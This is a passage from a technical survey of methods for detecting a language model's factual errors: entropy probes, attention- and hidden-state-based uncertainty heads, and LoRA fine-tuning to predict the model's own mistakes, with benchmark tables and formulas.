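In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such cases, which they call self-consistent errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. They built two test sets for each of four models and two datasets, one with only self-consistent errors alongside correct answers and the other with only inconsistent errors.

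| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Accuracy probe, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy can fall below chance because some correct answers vary while none of these errors do. If every wrong answer had zero entropy and a fifth of the right answers had more, four-fifths of the pairs of right and wrong answers would tie and the rest would be ranked in the wrong order, giving an AUROC of 0.40. The accuracy probe also performed worse, but it still detected many of the errors. Its training labels mark a repeated error as wrong, whereas an entropy probe's labels mark it only as low entropy.

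Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors fell sharply with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Entropy may therefore miss a larger share of mistakes as models grow.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues found the same weakness in Qwen3 4B. Many of its answers to TriviaQA questions, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero. Among these answers, an accuracy probe often scored the wrong ones as riskier than the right ones. They therefore trained a second logistic regression to combine the accuracy probe with the entropy probe. The combination had an average AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, almost as high as sampled entropy, without any sampling at test time. On the two medical datasets, it was hardly better than the accuracy probe alone and remained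 about 0.03 to 0.04 below sampled entropy.

They also tested answering only when the estimated risk was below a cut-off. For target error rates between 5% and 30%, they set the cut-off on one group of questions and measured the actual error rate on another. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the entropy probe missed the target by an average of 10.0 percentage points, and the combination reduced the gap to 6.9. For Qwen3 4B on the same dataset, the combination increased the gap from 24.5 to 38.7, so a better AUROC did not guarantee a safer cut-off.

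Uncertainty about an answer can also differ from unfamiliarity with its subject. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests Polish language models on real and invented entities. Sampled semantic entropy distinguished real entities from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.83, while a measure of how spread out the activations were in a single forward pass reached 0.94 to 0.98. Semantic entropy was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

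### Predicting the answers themselves

A single entropy score shows how much the answers vary, but not what they are. Phillips, Wu and colleagues tried to predict both. For each training question, they sampled 32 answers and used a text embedding model to turn each one into a vector, which they reduced to 16 numbers. Similar answers have nearby vectors. A small network then learned to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where the vectors would fall. Its output is a probability density q(z) made up of several overlapping bell curves, and the spread of this density serves as the uncertainty score:

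H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z)² dz

The integral is large when the density is concentrated in one place, which makes H₂ low. On TriviaQA, the score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.708, slightly better than the 0.699 for the spread of the 32 sampled vectors, possibly because sampling gives an uncertainty of zero whenever all the samples are the same, while the network can still give such questions different scores. The ordinary entropy probe did better than both, at 0.759.

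Unlike an entropy probe, the network can score an individual answer by the density at its position. For most models, this score distinguished the model's answer from a random answer to another question with an AUROC above 0.95. It was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62, because the density represents what the model is likely to say, and a plausible wrong answer can score as high as a correct one.

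The network also transferred fairly well between datasets. In tests on three models, networks trained on TriviaQA and tested on MMLU, or the reverse, scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than networks trained and tested on the same dataset. But for some models and settings, the predicted spread was almost uncorrelated with the spread of real samples. Phillips, Wu and colleagues recommend checking this correlation on held-out questions before using the method.

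### Other uses and cheaper sampling

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) uses entropy probes as part of a larger detector for models that answer from retrieved documents. The detector compares each token's predicted entropy with that of the parts of the document the model attended to most. It also measures how much the predicted entropy changes across each feed-forward block, the part of a layer thought to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10% over an earlier detector that made similar comparisons without entropy.

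*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) trains probes on entropy labels to test whether an agent's hidden states still carry its uncertainty after it reads web search results. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) predicts a related quantity, the total probability of all the ways to express one meaning, and uses it to speed up text generation.

Semantic entropy can also now be estimated from fewer samples, which reduces the advantage of a probe. Ciosek and colleagues matched the error detection of standard semantic entropy with 59% as many samples. Their method uses the probability of each sampled answer as well as the number of answers in each group. If the model gives "It's Paris" a probability of 0.7, all the answers that mean Paris must have a combined probability of at least 0.7, so even one sample gives some information about the entropy. The method then takes more samples only for questions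 where the estimate is still uncertain. It could also supply more accurate training labels for entropy probes, since the standard labels come from only ten samples.

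## Uncertainty heads attached to a frozen model

An uncertainty head is a module that learns to combine features of many tokens into a probability of error. It is larger than entropy probes and most accuracy probes, which score a single vector. Researchers train only the head and freeze the language model, so the model's weights and answers stay the same. Training a head together with adapters does change the model.

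Uncertainty heads are most useful for long answers. Suppose a model's biography of a singer includes the false claim that she won 20 Grammy Awards. The claim covers several tokens, but only "20" may be wrong. A single-vector probe works well only if someone picks the right token for it, whereas a head can use the whole claim and the surrounding text.

### The features

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which are different from uncertainty heads. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Uncertainty heads use these weights, the hidden states, the output probabilities, or some mixture of them.

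The simplest option is to join a token's hidden states from all L layers:

F_hidden(t) = [h₁(t), h₂(t), …, h_L(t)]

With 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, that makes 131,072 numbers per token.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used attention instead. They reasoned that a model summarizing a document is more likely to make things up when it attends to its own text rather than to the document. For each attention head and each new token, they computed

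lookback ratio = A_prompt / (A_prompt + A_generated)

where A_prompt is the average weight on a prompt token and A_generated the average weight on a token generated so far. If an attention head puts a total weight of 0.6 on a 100-token prompt and 0.4 on 20 generated tokens, the averages are 0.006 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.23. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged these over a stretch of text and fitted a logistic regression, using GPT-4o's labels for which stretches the source didn't support.

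On 8-token chunks of text, a hidden-state classifier trained on question answering had an AUROC of 0.97 on further question answering but only 0.58 on summaries. The lookback classifier scored 0.87 and 0.66. Lookback ratios leave out most of what a hidden state contains, which lowered the score on question answering but raised it on summaries. When the classifiers scored passages GPT-4o had already marked out, the two methods transferred about equally well.

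A classifier trained on one model's lookback ratios can also be used on another model. Llama 2 13B has 1,600 attention heads and the 7B model has 1,024, so Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear regression to convert the 13B model's ratios into the 7B model's. The 7B classifier then scored 0.74 and 0.78 on the marked stretches in the two cross-task tests, compared with 0.84 for classifiers trained on the 13B model. *LEMON* (2026) also learns from attention maps and aims to monitor new language models without retraining.

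He, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Factoscope*, followed the model's output token through the layers. A language model normally converts only its last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Factoscope applies the same conversion at every layer and finds the rank R of the token that the model eventually outputs. In the simplest version, the features are

F_rank(t) = [1/R₁(t), 1/R₂(t), …, 1/R_L(t)]

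so a layer contributes 1 if the token is already its top choice and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth. In GPT-2 XL, correct outputs, such as "Stanley" for the director of *The Shining*, rose in the ranking after layer 22. In wrong outputs, the rank was still fluctuating after layer 35. Factoscope also uses neuron activations, each layer's top probabilities, and the similarity between the top tokens of neighboring layers.

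Factoscope, by He and colleagues, is a network trained to place examples with the same label close together. It gives each new example the label of its nearest neighbor. Its accuracy was 96% to 98% across six models, compared with 80% to 86% for SAPLMA, the early hidden-state probe. When the researchers left one type of fact out of the training data, such as who wrote a book, Factoscope's average accuracy on that type fell to between 67% and 88%, depending on the model.

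The last two groups of features need little processing. One consists of the raw attention weights from the current token to each of the k tokens before it, for every layer and attention head:

F_attention(tᵢ) = [α(tᵢ → tᵢ₋₁), …, α(tᵢ → tᵢ₋ₖ)]

The other is the logarithms of the m highest probabilities from which the model picks the token:

F_probability(tᵢ) = [log p₁, log p₂, …, log pₘ]

Attention to the previous one or two tokens can help reveal a factual error. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B had to name what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One attention head in layer 29 usually put a high weight on the preceding token, and that weight dropped sharply at "falcon". Most other attention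 heads showed no such change. Across more answers, attention to the preceding token differed most between right and wrong answers. The difference was smaller one token further back and almost zero beyond that. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a model making something up relies more on what usually comes next in such texts and less on the immediate context.

They turned this into a detector that needs no training. In each layer, it picks the attention head with the highest average weight on the preceding token and computes a confidence for each token after the first:

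cᵢ = α × P(token i) + (1 − α) × aᵢ × cᵢ₋₁

Here aᵢ is the attention weight and α is a fixed constant. A low-confidence token therefore also lowers the confidence of the tokens after it. The method adds less than 1% to the running time, so a trained head has to be accurate enough to justify the labeled data it needs.

### From features to a probability

In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built UHead, which takes the last two groups of features as input. They used k = 2, which gives at most 2,048 attention weights per token for a model with 1,024 attention heads. UHead processes a response as follows.

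1. A small network shrinks each token's features to a shorter vector.
2. The head adds one of two learned vectors to each token. One marks the tokens of the claim under judgement, and the other marks the rest.
3. A small transformer encoder, with one or two layers, lets the tokens exchange information.
4. The head averages the encoder's outputs over the tokens of the claim.
5. A two-layer classifier turns the average into u, the probability that the claim is false.

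One head can score every claim in a biography because the tokens of the claim being scored are marked. When the Grammy claim's tokens are marked, the head scores that claim with the rest of the biography as context. The marks then move to the next claim, and the head repeats the calculation.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy

loss = −[y ln u + (1 − y) ln(1 − u)]

where y is 1 for a claim labelled false and 0 otherwise. If the Grammy claim is false, an estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.30.

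### Labelling 57,671 claims

The training data came from the model's own writing, which avoids the problems with planted errors. Shelmanov and colleagues had Mistral 7B Instruct write 3,300 biographies of fairly famous people, about whom it would get most things right and some wrong. GPT-4o then split the biographies into 57,671 short claims and labelled each as supported, unsupported or, if it was too general to check, unknown.

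GPT-4o labelled each claim by first reasoning about it at length and then reducing its verdict to one word. This worked substantially better than asking for the one-word verdict straight away. Labelling the biographies cost about $100, or less than 0.2 cents per claim.

### Results on new subjects and languages

The test sets had 100 prompts for each of eight subjects. The table gives PR-AUC for finding false claims by Mistral 7B. All the trained methods were trained only on biographies. CCP, the best untrained method overall, is a score based on token probabilities and a small entailment model.

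| Subject | Random | CCP | SAPLMA | Lookback Lens | Factoscope | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
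| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

UHead scored highest on every subject except landmarks, where SAPLMA led by 0.01. That lead is weak evidence that SAPLMA is better on landmarks, because those texts had only about 270 false claims. UHead's drop from 0.66 on biographies to 0.47 on movies does not by itself show poor transfer, because the score expected by chance also fell, from 0.29 to 0.10.

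For the Factoscope column, Shelmanov and colleagues fed Factoscope's features into their own transformer rather than testing the original system. The gap between 0.61 and 0.66 therefore mostly reflects the choice of features. The larger gap to SAPLMA reflects both features and architecture.

Adding other subjects to the training data hardly helped. The score on the held-out subject stayed the same in four cases and rose by 0.01 or 0.02 in three. But this was a weak test of diversity, because the extra data came from at most 700 texts, compared with 3,300 biographies.

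An uncertainty head for Gemma 2 9B, trained on English biographies, also worked in other languages. On German biographies its PR-AUC was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best other trained methods and 0.15 for chance. On Chinese it scored 0.54, compared with 0.48 for Lookback Lens, and on Russian the two tied at 0.58. SAPLMA and Factoscope, which use hidden states, scored only 0.33 and 0.35 on Chinese, below the 0.44 for average token entropy, which requires no training.

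GPT-4o labelled both the training and test claims, so part of the 0.66 may come from the head learning GPT-4o's labelling mistakes.

### Why hidden states did worse

Shelmanov and colleagues also trained the same kind of head on different features, tuning each version separately. The table gives PR-AUC as a percentage on the biographies they used for tuning.

| Features | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention weights and probabilities | 64.2 |
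| Lookback ratios | 60.9 |
| Attention weights, probabilities and hidden states | 58.9 |
| Factoscope features | 58.8 |
| Hidden states only | 58.2 |

Adding hidden states to the best features lowered the score by 5.3 points, even though the head could in principle have learned to give them no weight. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute the drop to hidden states encoding a lot about the subject matter, which makes it easy for the head to overfit. Heads with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those with attention features sometimes hadn't begun to overfit after ten.

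This is better evidence of overfitting in general than of overfitting to a subject, because the test texts were also biographies. A head with over 100,000 inputs per token can memorize details of 3,300 texts, and a larger training set might reduce overfitting.

### Size and running cost

UHead has about 10 million parameters and occupies 40 MB, which is small compared with a 7-billion-parameter model. It added 4.9% to the time needed to generate and score 800 texts, compared with 4.7% for SAPLMA and 8.6% for CCP. These figures exclude the time needed to split each response into claims, which GPT-4o did in the experiments. Shelmanov and colleagues expect that a small specialized model could do this with negligible overhead.

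Attention features also require a slower implementation of attention, because the fast ones never store the full set of weights. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took about 32 GPU-hours with attention features and 4 with hidden states.

### Heads that judge reasoning steps

ReProbe adapts the same design to step-by-step reasoning, scoring each step where UHead scores a claim. Its encoder has a single layer and processes one step at a time. Ni and colleagues trained it on about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen3 8B, with a language model labelling each step. (They put the cost of labelling at $200 in one place and over $2,000 in another.)

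The ReProbe paper compares its method with process reward models, which are separate language models trained to judge reasoning steps from the text. The best of these has 7 billion parameters, while ReProbe has fewer than 10 million. The table gives average PR-AUC for finding incorrect steps.

| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All eight test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
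| ReProbe, attention and probabilities | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| ReProbe, hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

Hidden states were the better features here, the reverse of Shelmanov and colleagues' finding. The gap between the two versions was widest on tasks absent from training, so hidden states don't always transfer badly. ReProbe's advantage over reward models varied. On Qwen3 32B's long, free-form reasoning, the best reward model averaged 0.613 and ReProbe averaged 0.585.

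Ni and colleagues tested what the transformer adds by training a linear probe and a transformer to label individual tokens, using the same hidden states and data. Average PR-AUC was 0.458 for the linear probe and 0.522 for the transformer. Averaging over each step's tokens before classification, as ReProbe normally does, raised the transformer's score to 0.582. The benefit came from mathematics and planning. On both sets of general questions, the linear probe scored about 0.01 higher than the full ReProbe.

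The experiment also helps address the concern that a head trained and tested on the same grader's labels may score well by learning that grader's tendencies. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the test steps, and it agreed with people on 95% of 17,067 human-labelled steps and on 87% to 99% of the steps in six smaller checks. The heads in the table were trained on labels that Qwen3 8B gave to its own steps. A hidden-state head trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels did slightly worse, averaging 0.582 against 0.604. It should have done better if the heads had mainly learned the test grader's tendencies. However, both graders were given the correct answer, so they could still share some mistakes.

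### Heads that judge whole responses

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, avoided model graders by training on mathematics and trivia questions with reference answers. Their head, Gnosis, has about 5 million parameters and uses hidden states from the last layer and attention maps from all layers. It compresses both to a fixed size, so it runs in about 25 milliseconds whether the limit on response length is 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. Producing the maps may take much longer, since a full map for 24,000 tokens has 576 million entries for each attention head.

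On Qwen3 1.7B, they compared Gnosis with a probe on the final answer token alone.

| Test | Single-token probe, AUROC | Gnosis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that correctness is a property of the whole response rather than of its last token. Part of the gain could come from simpler cues, such as response length, which a head with access to every token can easily detect.

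Their feature test comparing attention with hidden states produced a third result. Hidden states accounted for nearly all of the performance on TriviaQA, attention alone was slightly better than hidden states alone on MMLU-Pro, and the combination was best on mathematics. The best features seem to depend on the task and on how the head processes them, so it makes sense to test both feature types for each new use.

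*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a head that marks the tokens of the final conclusion and compares them with the rest of the reasoning. A second stage adjusts the probability using a judge model's verdicts on the individual steps. On HotpotQA, this reduced the Brier score to 0.049, compared with 0.157 for a standard correction. The same judge supplied the correctness labels, so some of the improvement may come from the second stage's access to information about the grader.

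In comparing the first-stage heads, they also retested the earlier methods. They gave every trained method about 2 million parameters, trained it on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to HotpotQA, and tested it on HotpotQA and three datasets not used in training. The scores are AUROCs.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.604 | 0.714 | 0.641 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.732 | 0.615 | 0.630 | 0.640 |
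| Factoscope | 0.712 | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.644 |
| UHead | 0.745 | 0.614 | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| ChainUQ | 0.759 | 0.625 | 0.751 | 0.658 |

UHead clearly beat SAPLMA on biographies, but in Yu and colleagues' test the two were never more than 0.016 apart. Their version of UHead had only a fifth of its original parameters, and they had less reason to tune it than their own method. The task was also different. A biography contains dozens of claims, and a head that marks tokens can judge each one in context. This helps less when there is only one final answer to judge.

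## Fine-tuning the model to predict its own errors

Probes and uncertainty heads use hidden states that the model computed for another purpose, predicting the next token. Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's weights, so that the hidden states themselves become more useful for predicting errors. Kadavath and colleagues did this for P(IK) by updating the whole model. Most later work uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

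W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the number in W. The correction, known as an adapter, stays separate from W, so switching it off restores the original model.

### Three set-ups

Kapoor and colleagues trained three estimators on the same graded answers to test whether frozen hidden states are enough to predict whether an answer is correct. In all three, the model first processes the question and the proposed answer.

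- Probe: a small neural network estimates P(correct) from the last layer's hidden state, and the model stays frozen.
- LoRA: the same network, but rank-8 adapters train along with it and can change the hidden states.
- LoRA + Prompt: the input also asks in words whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. Training adjusts the adapters so that the model gives the right option a high probability.

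The researchers used Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They drew roughly 20,000 training questions from 16 existing datasets covering science, common sense, reading comprehension and logical inference. They held out 2,000 examples for temperature scaling. They tested mainly on MMLU, which was not among the 16 datasets, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options.

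The frozen probe beat methods that need no training on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended ones, where LoRA + Prompt did best. Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the fine-tuned models, also did better than any model that was only prompted for its confidence, including Llama 3 models. Sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning gave good calibration but ranked answers poorly, while asking the model to state a probability did the reverse.

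The comparison puts probes at a slight disadvantage because it uses the last layer, which is often not the best one. A probe on a middle layer might have narrowed the gap.

### The penalty that keeps the model close to the original

With nothing to hold them back, the adapters could distort the model in ways that fit the training answers and nothing else. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

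loss = −ln(probability of the right label) + κ × JSD(p, q)

Here p is the original model's probability distribution for the next token, q is the tuned model's, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers applied it only at the tokens of the answer. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

Suppose the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.5 each. The average is 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is 0.10. It would be zero if the models agreed, and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. (One of the paper's tables calls the penalty KL, after a related measure that treats p and q differently. The appendix explains that neither direction of KL worked as well.)

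Averaged over the six models, the penalty cut expected calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%. AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so the penalty mostly corrected the size of the probabilities and hardly changed their order. Temperature scaling was supposed to make that correction, but it relies on held-out examples from the training datasets, and a model that has drifted far from its original state may need a different correction on new questions.

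### How much data, and how far it carries

Training sets ranged from 200 to 20,000 graded answers. About 1,000 gave most of the benefit, and returns shrank after about 5,000.

The tuned estimators also generalized to test questions that differed from their training data in several ways. Their training data had almost no social science, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on those subjects as on others. It also did only slightly worse when trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones, or the reverse, although going from multiple choice to open-ended was harder. On open-ended questions, LoRA + Prompt trained only on multiple choice still beat a probe trained on open-ended questions. On SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the tuned models gave the unanswerable ones lower confidence than prompting did.

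Fine-tuning had mixed results on programming problems. For the base version of Mistral 7B, which solved 17 of 62 problems, it raised AUROC from 66.2% to 85.1% and cut calibration error from 70.2% to 21.4%. For the instruction-tuned version, as described earlier, it improved only AUROC.

A small user study tested whether people use such scores. The 181 participants, about 20 per condition, answered multiple-choice questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. They tended to follow the model when a tuned estimator gave its answer a high confidence score, and largely ignored scores that the researchers had drawn at random. The estimator's scores improved accuracy more for the weakest participants than on average.

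### What the tuned model learns

A model tuned to predict its own errors might check the answer, or it might only recognize topics on which it often fails. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with a friend who dabbles in many languages. To predict when she will make a mistake, you could learn all the languages yourself, or you could record how often she makes mistakes in each one, recognize the language from its sound, and look up the rate.

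A control experiment tested how much of the performance comes from the question alone. It kept each question and its label but replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. A question labelled "correct" might now come with a false answer, so the estimator could learn only which questions the model tends to get right. The estimator did about as well as the frozen probe and much worse than the full method. Topic and difficulty therefore account for a good deal of the performance, and the rest depends on the match between question and answer.

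Kapoor and colleagues' next test suggests that the frozen probe's accuracy depended little on the model's internals. Classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings from sBERT and OpenAI were about as accurate as the probe. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B was also better than Llama 2 7B at predicting whether Llama 2 7B's answers were correct. They conclude that the estimates are probably not specific to the model being evaluated. However, Mistral is the stronger model and may have done better because it could answer more of the questions correctly. Llama's hidden states could therefore still contain useful information that Mistral lacked, even though Mistral predicted well without them.

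Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, asked what a tuned model relies on when the questions are unfamiliar. They trained adapters and a linear probe on ten open models to predict, before answering, the probability that the model would give to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. They then compared the predictions with that probability and with the consistency of the model's output:

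consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. If the favored option is wrong, the model's accuracy on the question is 0.01. A good error predictor should give this question a low score, but a predictor that detects only consistency will give it a high score.

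Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on held-out topics, but they tracked consistency more closely than accuracy when the topic was new. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the predictions of Qwen3.5 9B had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical specialties absent from training, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine.

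So on data unlike its training data, a tuned estimator may miss errors that the model makes confidently, as an entropy probe does. Yax and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, and their estimator was not given the answer. An estimator that is given the answer, like Kapoor and colleagues', might do better on such errors.

### Learning consistency first

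If consistency is what carries over to new topics, training on it first could reduce the number of correctness labels needed. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trains LoRA adapters and a linear head in two stages, both using the hidden state at the end of the question. In the first stage, the estimator learns to predict what share of 20 sampled answers agree with the model's greedy answer, which requires no answer key. In the second, it learns from a small number of correctness labels.

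The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, averaged over five datasets used in training and five others.

| Training | Datasets used in training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Consistency, then 1,000 correctness labels | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| About 560,000 correctness labels only | 0.862 | 0.858 |

With the first stage, training on 1,000 labels worked nearly as well as training on 560,000, but the gap was large without it. This qualifies Kapoor and colleagues' finding that 1,000 examples give most of the benefit. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice format differs from the training questions, the two-stage method still did better than training without the first stage, even when both were trained on all the labels. Training only a linear head, with no adapters, gave lower scores overall.

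The method needs fewer labels but still takes a lot of computation. The first stage used about 568,000 questions. Sampling 20 answers to each gives more than 11 million answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged whether they agreed. Two samples per question worked just as well, with a final AUROC of 0.844 on the training datasets. An estimate from two samples is noisy, but Ni and colleagues' adapters could average out the noise over so many questions.

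### The cost of a second pass

After this kind of training, a model may only be able to predict errors. Yax and colleagues report that their models could no longer answer questions with the adapters on. The usual solution is to generate the answer with the original weights, then switch the adapters on and process the text again. The adapters can't affect the answer's quality because they are off while the model writes it. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method with an adapter trained to write out reasoning about the model's uncertainty before giving a probability of error.

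The second pass can be slow when the context is long. As a model processes text, it stores two vectors per token at each layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them when later tokens attend to earlier ones. An ordinary adapter changes these vectors for every token, so the tuned model can't use the stored ones and has to process the whole conversation again.

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the adapter only from a short marker placed after the answer:

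- before the marker: K = XW
- from the marker on: K = X(W + BA)

X holds the token vectors entering the layer, and K holds the keys. The same rule applies to the values. Because the adapter changes nothing before the marker, it can reuse everything the original model stored. In tests on seven models, the checking step ran two to seven times faster with 250-token prompts, and more than 20 times faster for most models with the longest prompts. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds the method to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, so that the original model can also reuse what an adapter stored.

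The drawback is that an activated adapter has to use the hidden states the original model stored for the answer and can't improve them. Greenewald and colleagues found that it sometimes needs a higher rank as a result. Their certainty adapter outputs a digit from 0 to 9, standing for 5% to 95%. Its average error was 0.49 of a digit, compared with 0.50 for ordinary LoRA. The target digits came from another calibration method rather than directly from graded answers, so these errors measure how closely the adapters copy that method. The two do so about equally well, but the result doesn't show how well either one predicts mistakes.

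### Detecting invented details during generation

Applications that must stop a false claim as the model writes it can't wait to check the finished answer. Obeso and colleagues detect false claims in the same forward pass that generates the text. A linear head about 95% of the way through the model estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. They train the head together with LoRA adapters in the earlier layers, and the adapters stay active during generation.

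Their web-search labels mark whole phrases. In "born in 2002", though, perhaps only the final digits are wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × phrase loss

The token loss pushes up the score of every token in an invented phrase, while the phrase loss uses only the highest-scoring token in each phrase. Training starts with ω at 0 and raises it to 1, so the detector learns from many examples at first and later focuses on the tokens that reveal the error.

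The training data for the two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, consisted of about 25,000 responses from five models. The table gives results for the 70B model. The last two columns show the share of errors caught when the detector wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

| Test set | Best untrained method, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | With LoRA, AUROC | Linear probe, errors caught | With LoRA, errors caught |
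|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual responses | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% | 72% |
| Medical responses | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% | 95% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% | 65% |

Neither the medical nor the mathematics prompts appeared in training. The medical scores match those on familiar prompts, and the mathematics scores are well above chance even though a wrong solution usually contains no invented name or date. Adapters raised AUROC in every row, but on mathematics they reduced the number of errors detected at the 10% false-alarm rate.

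The TriviaQA scores make error prediction look easier than it is, because Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time.

Detectors trained on long responses transferred to trivia better than detectors trained on trivia transferred to long responses. For linear probes on the 8B model, training only on long responses lowered AUROC on trivia by less than 0.05, while training only on trivia lowered AUROC on long responses by about 0.10. Detectors also worked on other models' text, where their AUROCs were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on their own model's text. Detectors built on larger models did better, possibly because of the models' greater knowledge or because their adapters had more parameters.

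Obeso and colleagues asked each model whether a sentence from its own long response contained a hallucination, and got AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68. Fine-tuning the models with LoRA to answer yes or no hardly helped. This seems to conflict with Kapoor and colleagues' success with a question in words, but their models judged one short answer at a time, whereas Obeso and colleagues' models had to judge a sentence in the middle of a long text. Obeso and colleagues also note that a different prompt or training set might have worked better.

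### What the adapters do to the text

Adapters that stay on during generation can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues measured this change in Llama 3.1 8B using the KL divergence from the original model's token probabilities, how often GPT-4.1 preferred the new model's responses to the original's, and accuracy on MMLU. They tried two penalties, one on poor prediction of the training text and one on the KL divergence. The penalty's weight, λ, runs from 0 to 1.

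| Version | KL divergence | Preferred to original | MMLU | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, text penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The main detection results came from versions with the weak text penalty, which would noticeably damage the 8B model's writing. A strong KL penalty avoids this damage and lowers AUROC by only 0.004.

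Some changes looked like improvements. With a weak penalty and the head at the last layer, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes became more cautious. When asked about a sports referee, it still gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. On an anagram that the original model had answered wrongly, it replied that it could not find the solution. The researchers call these hand-picked examples anecdotal.

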